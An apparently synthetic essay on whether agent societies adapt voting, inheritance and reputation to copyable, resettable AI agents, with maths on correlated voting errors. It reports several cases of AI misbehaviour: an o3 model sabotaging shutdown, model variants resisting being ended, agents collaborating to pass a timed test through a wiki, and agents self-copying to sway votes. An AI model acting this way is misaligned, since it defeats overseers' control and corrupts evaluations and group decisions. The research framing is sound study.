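# Voting, inheritance and reputation among AI agents that can be copied and reset: testing whether agent societies invent institutions that fit them

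## Why human institutions may not fit AI agents that can be copied and reset

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and some form of memory, so it can carry out a task over many steps. An agent society is a group of agents that interact over time and have some freedom to make their own rules. Agents in these societies already hold votes, hand work over to one another and keep notes on whom to trust. They learned these practices from human writing about human societies, whose members are unique, remember the past and eventually die. Agents need not share any of those traits. An operator can copy an agent, wipe its working memory between sessions and run dozens of others on the same model. Researchers can test whether agent societies adapt their institutions to these differences or keep repeating the human forms.

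### Ten agents on one model

A publisher might set ten agents to look after its online archive, all running on one model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, and every copy of the model has the same ones. Nothing that happens to an agent at work changes them. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) stress in *Dissociative Identity* that a model meets each new interaction with identical weights, however the previous interaction went. Each of the ten agents is an instance, meaning one running copy of the model with its own conversation and task. The publisher can start or stop an instance in seconds.

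An instance can work only with the text in its context window, which Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* describes as a "working memory". The window holds the agent's instructions, every message, every file the agent opens and everything it writes. When the window fills, a common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and starts again from the summary. *Context engineering*, a guide for developers (He, 2026), calls this "lossy by design". The agent loses more when a session ends, because the next one starts with no memory of what it learned. Both events are context resets. Agents work around them by keeping memory files, text they save outside the window and read again later.

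*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, gives an outside observer's account of the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue shared goals. After forty actions, an agent there decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it grows too long. This process tends to preserve conclusions and drop doubts. For example, an agent records "I verified before reporting" but loses the details of the check, and in its next session it accepts the line without question. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, wrote that it inherits itself "in summary form".

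After a month at the archive, agent 4's file is full of notes on copyright and agent 7's is full of notes on broken links. Since the two agents have the same weights, that text is most of what distinguishes them. If they swapped files and any personal instructions, agent 4 would behave much like agent 7. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly contrasts agents with people, because an agent is continuous at the level of the model while its working context resets often.

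Whether agents share weights or lose their working memory depends on their set-up. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers there chose to add context resets to the software around one model because it tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the limit of its context window. Agents in the AI Village also lose their working memory, but they don't all share the same weights because their models come from several companies.

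### What it means for an institution to fit

An institution is a lasting rule or practice that assigns roles, rights and duties, such as an election, a will or a credit score. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) break institutions down into the positions that members can hold, the claims and duties that go with them, the information that reaches each member and the facts that persist. They argue that human institutions bundle these things in ways that suit human limits. A service contract, for example, assumes that the same party has the skill, makes the promise, does the work, answers for it and collects the money. This usually holds for a plumber, who cannot hand over a copy of the skill, but an agent's operator can copy the agent's skill without moving its account or contract.

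An institution fits a group when the assumptions behind it are true of that group and it does its job there. An institution can meet one condition without the other. Suppose the ten agents adopt a rule that the longest-serving agent chairs their meetings. The assumption behind the rule is that agents gain experience as they serve. If the agents keep no notes, they gain none, but the rule still works well as a quick way to pick a chair. By this definition the rule does not fit the group, although the agents would have little reason to abolish it.

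Someone has to specify an institution's job before anyone can judge whether it does that job. Gurney and Morstatter separate three questions: whether an institution is coherent on its own terms, whether its members have the capacities to run it, and whether the resulting behaviour meets a declared criterion. A tester who chooses the criterion after seeing the results can pick one that makes the institution look like either a fit or a misfit.

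The facts about agents narrow the choice of institutions but don't settle it. In a small simulation, Gurney and Morstatter gave each of sixteen route-planning providers an exact copy of its planner and ran the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules. Under the first, the copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and kept its pay. Under the second, it was extra capacity that the original owner licensed out, with no new participant. Under the third, it was a successor that took on the original's standing commitment but not its money. The technical record, including routes and completion times, was identical in all three runs. The runs differed in which participants existed, who owed the work and who got paid. The simulation could not show which arrangement holds up best, because every task succeeded and no shared obligation went unmet.

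### Three claims, each possibly wrong in part

Voting, inheritance and reputation look especially exposed, and for each there is a blunt claim to test.

Voting may mean little among copies of one model. A vote helps a group of people partly because each voter judges separately, so individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Ten instances with the same weights are liable to make the same mistake, and then ten ballots carry hardly more information than one. This argument is least convincing where the agents' notes differ. If agent 4 has spent a month on copyright and agent 7 has not, their ballots draw on different evidence, even though the same weights process it. Besides pooling judgement, votes also settle arguments and give a say to members whose interests diverge.

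*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability, uses imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to argue that whether copies count as one agent or several depends on whether their interests diverge. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts deters nobody, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy so long as either gets her way, the law has to treat them as one. Applied to voting, this reasoning gives ten copies with a single shared goal one vote between them, and ten copies with rival goals ten votes.

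Votes can also go wrong among agents that don't share weights. During a game with hidden saboteurs in the AI Village, a DeepSeek agent mistook bad indentation in a GPT-5 agent's code for a secret message. The group, which ran on models from several companies, voted GPT-5 out.

The next claim is that inheritance assumes that owners die. A will settles what happens to people's property once they can no longer use it. When agent 4's session ends, its weights and notes are still stored, and the publisher can resume it the next day or start two copies of it, so nothing has to pass to anyone else.

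That may go too far, because some agents do face a kind of ending. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on budgets that shrank with every call to the model, and treated an empty budget as death. No agent earned enough to keep going, and the researchers ended up paying an allowance. Some questions of succession also arise when no agent ends. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that two copies can hold identical memories while only the authorised one may resume as the sole continuation, so somebody has to decide which copy that is.

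What an AI agent counts as its own ending also seems to depend on its training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained variants of five openly available models on short dialogues that only stated what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Before this training, fewer than 1% of answers called an identical copy "me". The variants trained to identify with the running instance became 52 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to end their process and give the work to a new one with the same weights. The variants trained to identify with their weights objected to losing those weights, but they accepted a shutdown in 74% of their decisions if an identical copy would take over, against 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model. These results all come from choices in written scenarios, so agents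 in a running society may behave differently. Still, agents that regard each instance as an individual might find wills as useful as people do.

One argument against relying on reputation for AI agents is that it assumes continuous memory. Among people, a bad reputation warns others and also hurts its owner, who remembers how it came about. Hu and colleagues argue that neither effect works properly for agents. They list eight conditions that reputation depends on, including a persistent identity, memory and a name that is hard to replace, and they trace all eight to the human body, which lasts, suffers and is hard to duplicate. They also imagine a "virtual jail", in which text in an agent's context window describes its punishment for past misconduct. The agent may well produce contrite sentences, but the lesson disappears after a reset. Agents can lose their names just as easily. *Tempting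 the Agent* (2026), which looks at markets where agents trade, argues more conditionally that reputation alone may fail to discipline behaviour where an identity is easy enough to abandon and recreate.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents, which is probably too strong. The other nine agents can record agent 7's broken promises, whether or not agent 7 remembers them, and refuse to work with it. A memory file can also preserve the lesson through a reset, provided nobody edits it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough deposit could make throwaway names uneconomical, although they count that as economic regulation rather than reputation.

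### Why this is a natural test

An experimenter testing whether a group designs rules for its own situation would ordinarily have to invent an odd situation and hope that the participants take it seriously. Experiments with AI agents don't need an invented situation, because copying, shared weights and resets are ordinary conditions of the agents' work. This matters more for language models than for people, since a model that plays along with a story may simply follow the conventions of stories.

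These conditions also occur outside the laboratory. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines a case from June 2026, when thousands of agents taking a timed test run by OpenAI found that they could edit a small public wiki and began to help one another pass. Each agent lasted an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so anything one batch passed on to the next went through the wiki's pages. Within a day, the agents shared a set of names and a way of phrasing messages. Most other records from outside the laboratory come from platforms built for agents, such as the social network Moltbook.

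The test rests on two predictions. An agent society that only repeats human templates, the institutional forms found in human societies and hence in training data, should keep those forms where they do not work. It would still give ten copies one vote each, or draw up wills for agents that nobody ever shuts down. A society that responds to its situation should change the forms, perhaps by weighting ballots by the notes behind them or attaching a track record to a model and its instructions instead of a name. Keeping a human form is not in itself a failure. Every institution on record comes from human societies, and Gurney and Morstatter concede that a careful search on behalf of agents may keep leading back to the familiar ones.

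Neither outcome is conclusive on its own. A badly fitting form may survive because the designers built it in. If the publisher's software gives the ten agents a voting tool and no other way of deciding, they will vote, but only because the publisher designed it that way. Defaults have the same effect less visibly. Many agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents, settled on similar memory systems, with one file for lasting lessons and others for daily logs. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) acknowledges that shared defaults may partly explain this, but takes the agents' active debate about alternatives as a sign that they were doing more than reproducing a template.

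An institution that fits the agents well can also be misleading evidence of invention, because the model may have read about it. In OpenLife, an agent called sami rewrote its description of itself around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The group later began to sign one another's memory records, so that established members could vouch for an agent as a continuing peer. It also drew up a procedure for agreeing that an agent's host machine had died before an encrypted copy moved elsewhere. These practices suit agents that lose their memory and can be copied, but amnesiacs who leave notes to themselves are common in fiction, and the signing scheme is a "Web of Trust", a name that users of email encryption gave to much the same idea in the 1990s.

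During the OpenLife run, Masumori and colleagues also removed a default instruction against self-preservation, told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world" and did not hide the project's aims. They say they cannot cleanly separate the rise in self-started activity from the new framing, and they suspect that exposure to the project's ideas primed some of the agents' reflections on themselves.

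Agents can also adopt an institution by copying it, without recalling it or working it out from their situation. On the wiki, agents mostly copied whatever they could see. If two in ten recent usernames contained the word Scout, about two in ten newcomers put Scout in theirs. Only 6% of the parts that made up the names were new. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the distribution of names with a model that combines copying with a little random novelty and ignores usefulness. A voting rule or reputation scheme could spread through an agent society in the same way, whether or not it fit, because an early page happened to describe it. The number of agents that adopted it would then be very weak evidence that any of them had worked it out.

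## Recording what the agents share, what they keep and who counts as one agent

To judge whether agents have fitted an institution to their situation, a tester first has to find out what that situation is. Shared weights, lost working memory and easy copying can each hold fully, partly or not at all. Five agents may run on one model or on three. An agent may lose its conversation every evening and get most of it back the next morning. If the tester assumes the wrong conditions, a sensible institution can look like a thoughtless imitation of a human one. For example, one vote per agent is a reasonable rule for agents that run on different models.

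### What to look up in logs and configuration

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because its documentation, as of late November 2026, describes the settings in enough detail to answer most of the questions below. The answers will differ on other platforms. In Claude Code, the main agent can start helpers called subagents, which do part of a job and report back.

1. Do the agents have the same weights? By default, a helper runs on the model of the agent that started it, but the exceptions are easy to miss. The main agent can pick another model when it starts a helper, and so can the person who wrote the helper's definition. If the user has set up fallback models, the software can switch a helper to one of them when its own model is unavailable. When the main agent runs on Claude Fable, the built-in helper for searching files runs on Claude Opus or on Fable, depending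 on how the user connects. The tester therefore needs a record of the model that each instance actually ran on, and the configuration file alone won't supply it.

2. Do they have the same instructions? Each helper gets standing instructions from its definition, a task message that the main agent writes on the spot and, in most cases, the project's instruction files. Two built-in helpers for research and planning skip those files. Since the task message appears in no configuration file, the tester has to save the full opening text of every context window. If the main agent asked five helpers to "confirm" that a photograph has a licence, their agreement may owe something to that verb.

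3. Do they have the same tools? An agent without a tool for writing files can't keep a ledger, and one without a messaging tool can't campaign for a rule. Claude Code removes some built-in tools from helpers that run in the background, including tools that their definitions ask for, and it usually gives no error message. A helper that never contributes to the group's rulebook may simply have had no means of doing so.

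4. What survives a reset, who can edit it, and do the agents share it? Claude Code keeps two kinds of lasting text. Anthropic distinguishes instruction files, which people write, from "auto memory", which the model writes for itself, and both load at the start of every session. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), the software also reloads both after it compresses a long conversation. Helpers don't receive the main agent's notes. A helper's definition can give it a memory directory of its own, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file load at the start. A note on line 300 survives the reset, yet the helper won't see it unless it opens the file. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a system for personal agents, goes further in keeping memories apart. Each agent there has a separate store, so agents that run side by side share no notes at all. A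 tester can check for sharing by planting a harmless invented fact in one agent's notes and asking the others about it.

5. Who can copy, stop or rewind an agent? Helpers in Claude Code can start helpers of their own, up to three layers below the main agent. By default, 20 can run at once, and there is no limit on the total over a session. The main agent can also start a fork, a helper that begins with its entire conversation, without waiting for a request. The operator can switch all this off. Agents that can't make copies have little occasion to write rules about copying, so the absence of such rules would tell a tester nothing. Rewinding needs a record too. As *The Artificial Self* points out, a person who can roll a conversation back learns from every attempt, while the AI starts blank each time. An operator who rewinds a group until it produces an interesting constitution has also picked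 the result, so the log should include the abandoned attempts.

6. Does a name stay with the same agent? A new helper in Claude Code can take the name of an earlier one. The software then refuses to deliver messages that were meant for the earlier helper, but a reader of the transcript gets no such protection. Agent IDs are a safer thing to record than names.

7. What do the agents know about all this? The tester should search the opening texts and memory files for anything about copies, models or resets. Even one sentence can matter. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that the computer held the model's only copy, resistance to shutdown increased among the models that had already shown it. *The Artificial Self* also describes experiments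 in which telling an AI to identify with its weights, its persona or some other unit changed its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

An agent's account of itself is weak evidence on any of these points. Zhenyu Zhao and Roy Zhao warn in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that a fresh session asked who it is may answer with the name of its software, account, host machine or model. Asking also gives the agent a cue, so such questions should wait until the end of a run.

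The record should also include the software's version number. Before version 2.1.304 of Claude Code, a helper could forget its most recent work if the main agent resumed it right after it finished. Two runs with identical experiment settings, one before that update and one after, could therefore differ in how much the agents remembered.

### Why nobody can simply count the agents

Even a complete record does not settle how many agents it describes. Arbel and colleagues begin *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. Someone lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults a service that runs on GPT-7, while a group of small Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's devices, coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using a defence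 contractor's network without permission. Claude finds that the AI agents had traded data with MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes. Nobody claims that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

Arbel and colleagues then ask how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes might be one agent, since they started as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The GPT-7 service might count separately because another company made its model, or belong with the Claudes because they worked closely together.

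They split the problem in two. Thin identity ties every action of an AI to a human principal, the person it acts for, much as banking rules require banks to know their customers. Thick identity separates the AIs from one another by sorting them into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved. They argue that thin identity isn't enough, and compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when an employee went on a murderous rampage. Such a system would give the employee, who was in the best position to prevent the crime, no reason to do so. AI agents likewise make many choices that no human reviews.

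Thick identity is difficult because goals need not follow any boundary that appears in a log. Arbel and colleagues imagine two Claude instances with the same weights, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The two might cooperate because a flight gets booked either way, or they might fight over the destination. An agent can also receive new weights, instructions and conversation one after another until nothing of the original is left, and it isn't obvious when it has become a different agent.

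### A legal remedy and its critics

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid having to count agents by creating the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AI in charge would use a cryptographic master key to issue tokens with limited permissions to other AIs. One instance might get permission to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid token as the A-corp's act, however many AIs were involved, and a public registry would link the A-corp to its owners.

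That addresses thin identity. For thick identity, the proposal relies on incentives. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the holder of the master key would give broad powers only to AIs that it expected to share its goals. A-corps that gave those powers to the wrong AIs would lose their assets and disappear. On this account, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent, and there would never be a legal need to examine how it works inside.

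One objection is that this treats AIs like people. Fines and prison work on people because they feel fear and loss, and an AI may feel neither. Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty only requires a system that pursues goals and adjusts when something gets in its way. Another objection is that an A-corp would supply property to an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They answer that courts could see and seize the property, and that an AI with a lawful way to gather resources gains less by going rogue. A third worry is that A-corps would come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues argue that the profits might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

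Other legal scholars reject businesses run by AIs or see no need for them. Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think that existing technical and commercial systems constrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with the people and companies that deploy them.

The incentive argument looks like the weakest part of the proposal, because the human owner can take the money out. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose AI has different goals won't naturally want to fund them, and might withdraw the A-corp's assets and close it. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets as they like. Without such an arrangement, an AI with private goals has less to lose when a court seizes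 the A-corp's property. Nobody has yet set up an A-corp, so the claim that each would settle into a single agent is untested.

The tokens would be useful to a tester even without the corporation. If each instance signs its actions with its own credential, the tester can see from the log which instance did what before anyone has decided which instances make up one agent.

### One main agent and five helpers

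Philosophers and engineers count AI agents in different ways. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who chat with an AI are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of their conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. By that standard, two conversations with one model involve two entities. Zhao and Zhao define a persistent agent by its identity record, memory and code, and treat the model as a replaceable part. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers the question of where the entity is located reasonably interesting but ultimately fruitless. A tester doesn't have to settle on one definition, because different institutions need different counts.

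Suppose agent 4, the publisher's copyright specialist, has to check 500 old photographs for missing licences. It starts five helpers on its own model, gives each a hundred photographs, collects five summaries and updates its memory file. The helpers are not forks and have no memory files.

| Count by | Number of agents | Institution that this count suits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One | A vote meant to find the right answer |
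| Memory | One with a lasting file; six while the helpers' transcripts exist | Inheritance |
| Running process | Six during the job, one afterwards | Quotas and rules for dividing work |
| Responsible person | One | Liability, and reputation with outsiders |

Counting by weights suits a vote on a puzzling licence code, because all six instances are liable to misread it in the same way. It may undercount the independent judgments, since agent 4's file may hold something about the code that the helpers never saw.

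Memory is the natural unit for inheritance, which depends on what an agent leaves behind. Agent 4 leaves a file that a successor could use. Each helper leaves a transcript and a summary, which agent 4 already has. Claude Code stores transcripts for 30 days by default, and within that time the main agent can resume a finished helper with its whole history, including its earlier reasoning. A rule for passing on the helpers' knowledge could therefore use the transcripts until the software deletes them, after which only agent 4 has anything to hand over.

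The number of running processes matters when agents compete for something scarce. Six processes use six shares of the publisher's computing budget and can overwrite one another's files. Claude Code's limit of 20 helpers also counts running processes. Giving each process a vote would work poorly, though, because agent 4 could get more votes by starting more helpers.

An editor at the publisher started agent 4 and answers for all six instances. A photographer who finds her picture published online without a licence needs to know whom to bill and whether she can trust the publisher with her work. It doesn't matter to her which instance made the mistake. Inside the group, a reputation attached to the editor would be too coarse, because the same editor may also run agent 7. Colleagues who want to know whether agent 4 gives good copyright advice need a record tied to its model, instructions and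 memory file.

The counts can change separately. If agent 4 had started the helpers on a smaller model from another company, counting by weights would give two agents, and the other three counts would stay the same.

### Ten names and missing memories

When a transcript shows Ada, Bruno and eight others debating a rule and then adopting it, the ten names may not represent ten independent minds. The operator may have made up the names, or the main agent may have done so, as it sometimes does in Claude Code without being asked. If all ten ran on one model with the same instructions and no notes of their own, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion.

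A single name can also mislead testers about who counts as one agent. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which Paul, a long-running agent on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped speaking as Paul although it still remembered being Paul. Testers would have recorded either the same agent or a new one, depending on whether they went by its memory or its voice.

Agents may also remember more between sessions than people tend to assume. The platform may load saved notes before the agent does anything, the agent may be able to read old transcripts, and experiments on agent societies, such as Emergence World, can give agents their own memory systems. A reputation scheme that looks pointless among agents with no memory may make sense when they have these ways to remember.

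A short test in a spare session can show which case applies. The tester asks an agent about an event from the previous session before it has opened any files, then asks again after it has had time to use its tools. If the agent answers correctly the first time, the platform has loaded the memory for it. If it answers correctly only the second time, the memory exists but the agent has to look for it, and in an ordinary session it may never do so.

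## Voting: how much a ballot among copies can tell

Once a tester knows which agents run on the same model and which notes each can read, the tester can judge how the agents vote. Some votes pool members' judgments on a question whose right answer is uncertain, as in a jury. Others settle whose interests count when members want different things, as in an election. Copying causes trouble for the first kind because copies share their mistakes, and for the second because an agent can copy itself to add voters to its own side.

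### What a jury gains from its size

The case for pooling judgments rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each voter has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Suppose also that the voters make mistakes independently, so one voter's mistake gives no clue to anyone else's. Then the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if eleven voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

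A majority's accuracy can improve slowly as voters are added. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, estimates that voters who are right 55% of the time would need about 1,400 votes to bring the majority's error rate down to one in a thousand.

Copies strain the independence assumption, and statisticians measure the damage with the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones:

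n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The n voters count as n independent votes when r is 0, and as a single vote when r is 1, because they then all err on the same questions. The formula comes from the variance of the average vote. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Correlation raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1) r)/n, because shared errors don't cancel out. Setting that equal to σ²/n_eff and solving for n_eff gives the formula.

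At a correlation of r = 0.8, ten voters count as 1.22 independent votes and a hundred count as 1.25. The number never exceeds 1/r, however many voters join. Aksu points out that even at a mild correlation of r = 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten.

### Different models already make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for a varied-looking panel of nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer.

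The average correlation across the 36 pairs of models was 0.391, which makes nine votes worth about 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes, allowing for some items being harder for everyone, and that panel scored about 94%. All nine real models were wrong together on 51 items, which would be expected to happen less than once with independent voters. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

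Nobody would have known beforehand that Qwen3-32B was the best judge, so a panel may still be sensible for someone who can't tell good models from bad. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be defensible readings, since people disagreed about many of these sentences too. But on two other sets of items, the best model beat the panel by larger margins of 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the ballots closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers to learn from.

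Questions with an answer key show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of its multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that option often won the vote.

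### Measurements on copies of one model

Those panels mixed models, so their results probably overstate how well a group of copies would do. Li and Hai (2026) tested a case closer to the publisher's archive in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, marking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code and judging whether answers were true. Each model judged every item once without randomness and three more times at a moderate temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The three random runs are in effect three copies with the same weights and instructions.

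Across the 174,384 votes, the correlation between runs of one model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. Taking the majority vote of three runs of one model reduced the expected loss from mistakes by only 0.001 on average.

These are latent correlations, so 0.84 can't be used directly in the formula for n_eff. Li and Hai assume that a hidden score lies behind each yes or no, and they estimate how strongly those scores correlate. The votes themselves usually correlate less. The copies also had no notes of their own. Agents that have spent a month on different work should agree less, though Li and Hai did not test how much less.

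Discussion before a vote can make the result even less informative. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, through three rounds in which the copies answered, read each other's answers and answered again. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies' agreement was already about 0.97 before the debate (1 is complete agreement). After it, thirty copies gave hardly more variety of answers than a single copy.

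On maths word problems, which allow any number as an answer, agreement started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 with debate. The thirty debaters ended up with about 1.8 answers' worth of variety, against about six in comparison teams, where each copy reread only its own earlier answer or saw answers to unrelated problems. Copies corrected themselves during debate, but so did those in the comparison teams, and Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute most of the improvement to taking a second look. Agreement isn't the same as shared error, because copies can also agree on the right answer. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured shared errors instead, the value of extra copies still levelled off, with or without debate.

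Giving copies different instructions made no detectable difference to their group score in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026). Eight copies of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b voted on the answer to each of 50 olympiad-level maths problems. Some copies had to try small cases first, while others had to work backwards or classify the problem before solving it. Three different mixtures of instructions solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. When all eight copies had the same instructions, they solved 39.3 on average over 21 runs, with scores ranging from 34 to 42.

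Nitarach attributes this to the copies' errors already being independent, because all 19 correlations in the analysis came out negative. But the method used would give a negative correlation whatever the copies did. Nitarach calculated each correlation within a single problem, using the share of correct copies on that problem as the baseline. With N copies, this always gives −1/(N − 1): −0.5 for three copies and −0.143 for eight. The method also leaves out every problem that all the copies got right or all got wrong, which is where shared errors would show. It is therefore still unknown whether the different instructions made the copies err separately. To estimate r, a tester has to compare the copies across many questions.

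### What a majority of copies can still do

A vote among copies can still have some value. Suppose the publisher's agents must decide whether old photographs need a licence. On 80% of the photographs, a copy is right 70% of the time. On the other 20%, it is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because the captions use an abbreviation that the model tends to misread. Overall, one copy is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%).

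Now eleven copies vote. On the ordinary photographs their majority is right 92% of the time, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. On the misleading ones it is right only 8% of the time, because the vote reinforces the common mistake. The total is about 75%, so voting has added 13 points by cancelling the copies' random errors. With more copies, the 92% rises towards 100%, the 8% falls towards zero, and the total rises towards 80% without passing it.

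Eleven independent voters who were each right 62% of the time would do only a little better as a group, at about 80%, but a group of 101 would be right more than 99% of the time. The average correlation between the copies' errors in this example is only about 0.11, so a group's accuracy can have a firm limit even when its members look fairly independent on average.

A cleverer way of counting doesn't help either, because a split of 70 to 30 looks the same whether the 70 are right or misled. Aksu proves that as the number of copies grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each copy is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100%, and correlation only slows this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that even the best possible way of combining the answers leaves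 some error. The proof assumes a Gaussian copula, in which one shared random factor pushes all the voters' hidden scores up or down together. That factor sometimes pushes every voter's chance of being right below one half, so some error remains however many voters there are.

Li and Hai give a formula for the error floor under the same kind of model. If each agent is right with probability p and the latent correlation is ρ, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, the vote is wrong about 14% of the time at ρ = 0.6, a typical value for different models, and about 18% of the time at ρ = 0.84, the average for runs of one model.

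Correlated errors also undermine the rule that everybody must agree. If five independent reviewers would each approve a bad change to the website 25% of the time, all five approve it about once in a thousand cases. If they always err together, they approve it in 25% of cases, as often as a single reviewer would. Li and Hai show that a unanimous yes can even be weaker evidence than a slightly divided one. This can happen when the reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, because complete agreement is then a sign that they are making the same mistake.

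How many yes votes a group should require depends mostly on how much harm its mistakes would do. In Li and Hai's tests, adjusting the threshold to the harm from wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for the correlations raised the reduction to just under 16%. It is therefore sensible for agents to require more votes to delete a file than to rename one, but human committees also set higher thresholds for riskier decisions, so a tester can learn little from this about whether the agents have thought about being copies.

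Checking an answer often works better than voting on it. Aksu considers a check that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four, so an answer with a 55% chance of being right rises to 83%. Passing five such checks raises the chance above 99.9% if their errors are independent, while voting alone would need those 1,400 ballots. Independence is as demanding a condition for checks as for votes. Five copies rereading the same caption are likely to miss the same abbreviation, whereas reading the photographer's contract adds evidence that no copy had.

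### Stuffing the ballot by copying

Agents whose interests differ can also sway an election by copying themselves. Suppose six of the ten archive agents want to spend the month's computing budget on scanning new material and four want to spend it on repairing links. With one vote each, scanning wins by six to four. If each of the four copies itself once before the ballot, link repair wins by eight to six, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything. The six can copy themselves too, and then the result depends on who can start the most copies.

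People can't quickly gain votes by having children, because a new voter takes about eighteen years to raise and may grow up to disagree with its parents. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could qualify as persons in the political sense without being able to feel anything, but it acknowledges that "one person, one vote" assumes separate persons who can be counted. Systems that copy and merge don't fit that assumption.

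Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, examined this problem for machine minds that might deserve moral consideration. They point out that ordinary democratic principles would give such minds control over politics, property and public spending as soon as they outnumbered everyone else. If people could duplicate themselves, Shulman and Bostrom expect that they would change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", for example by requiring anyone who makes copies to share a single vote with them. They argue that if this rule would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds. Under such a rule, the four agents in the archive and their four copies would hold half a vote each, and scanning would still win by six to four.

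In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman write that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of minds. They also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the incentive to make them. That would penalize copies that had no say in how they were made.

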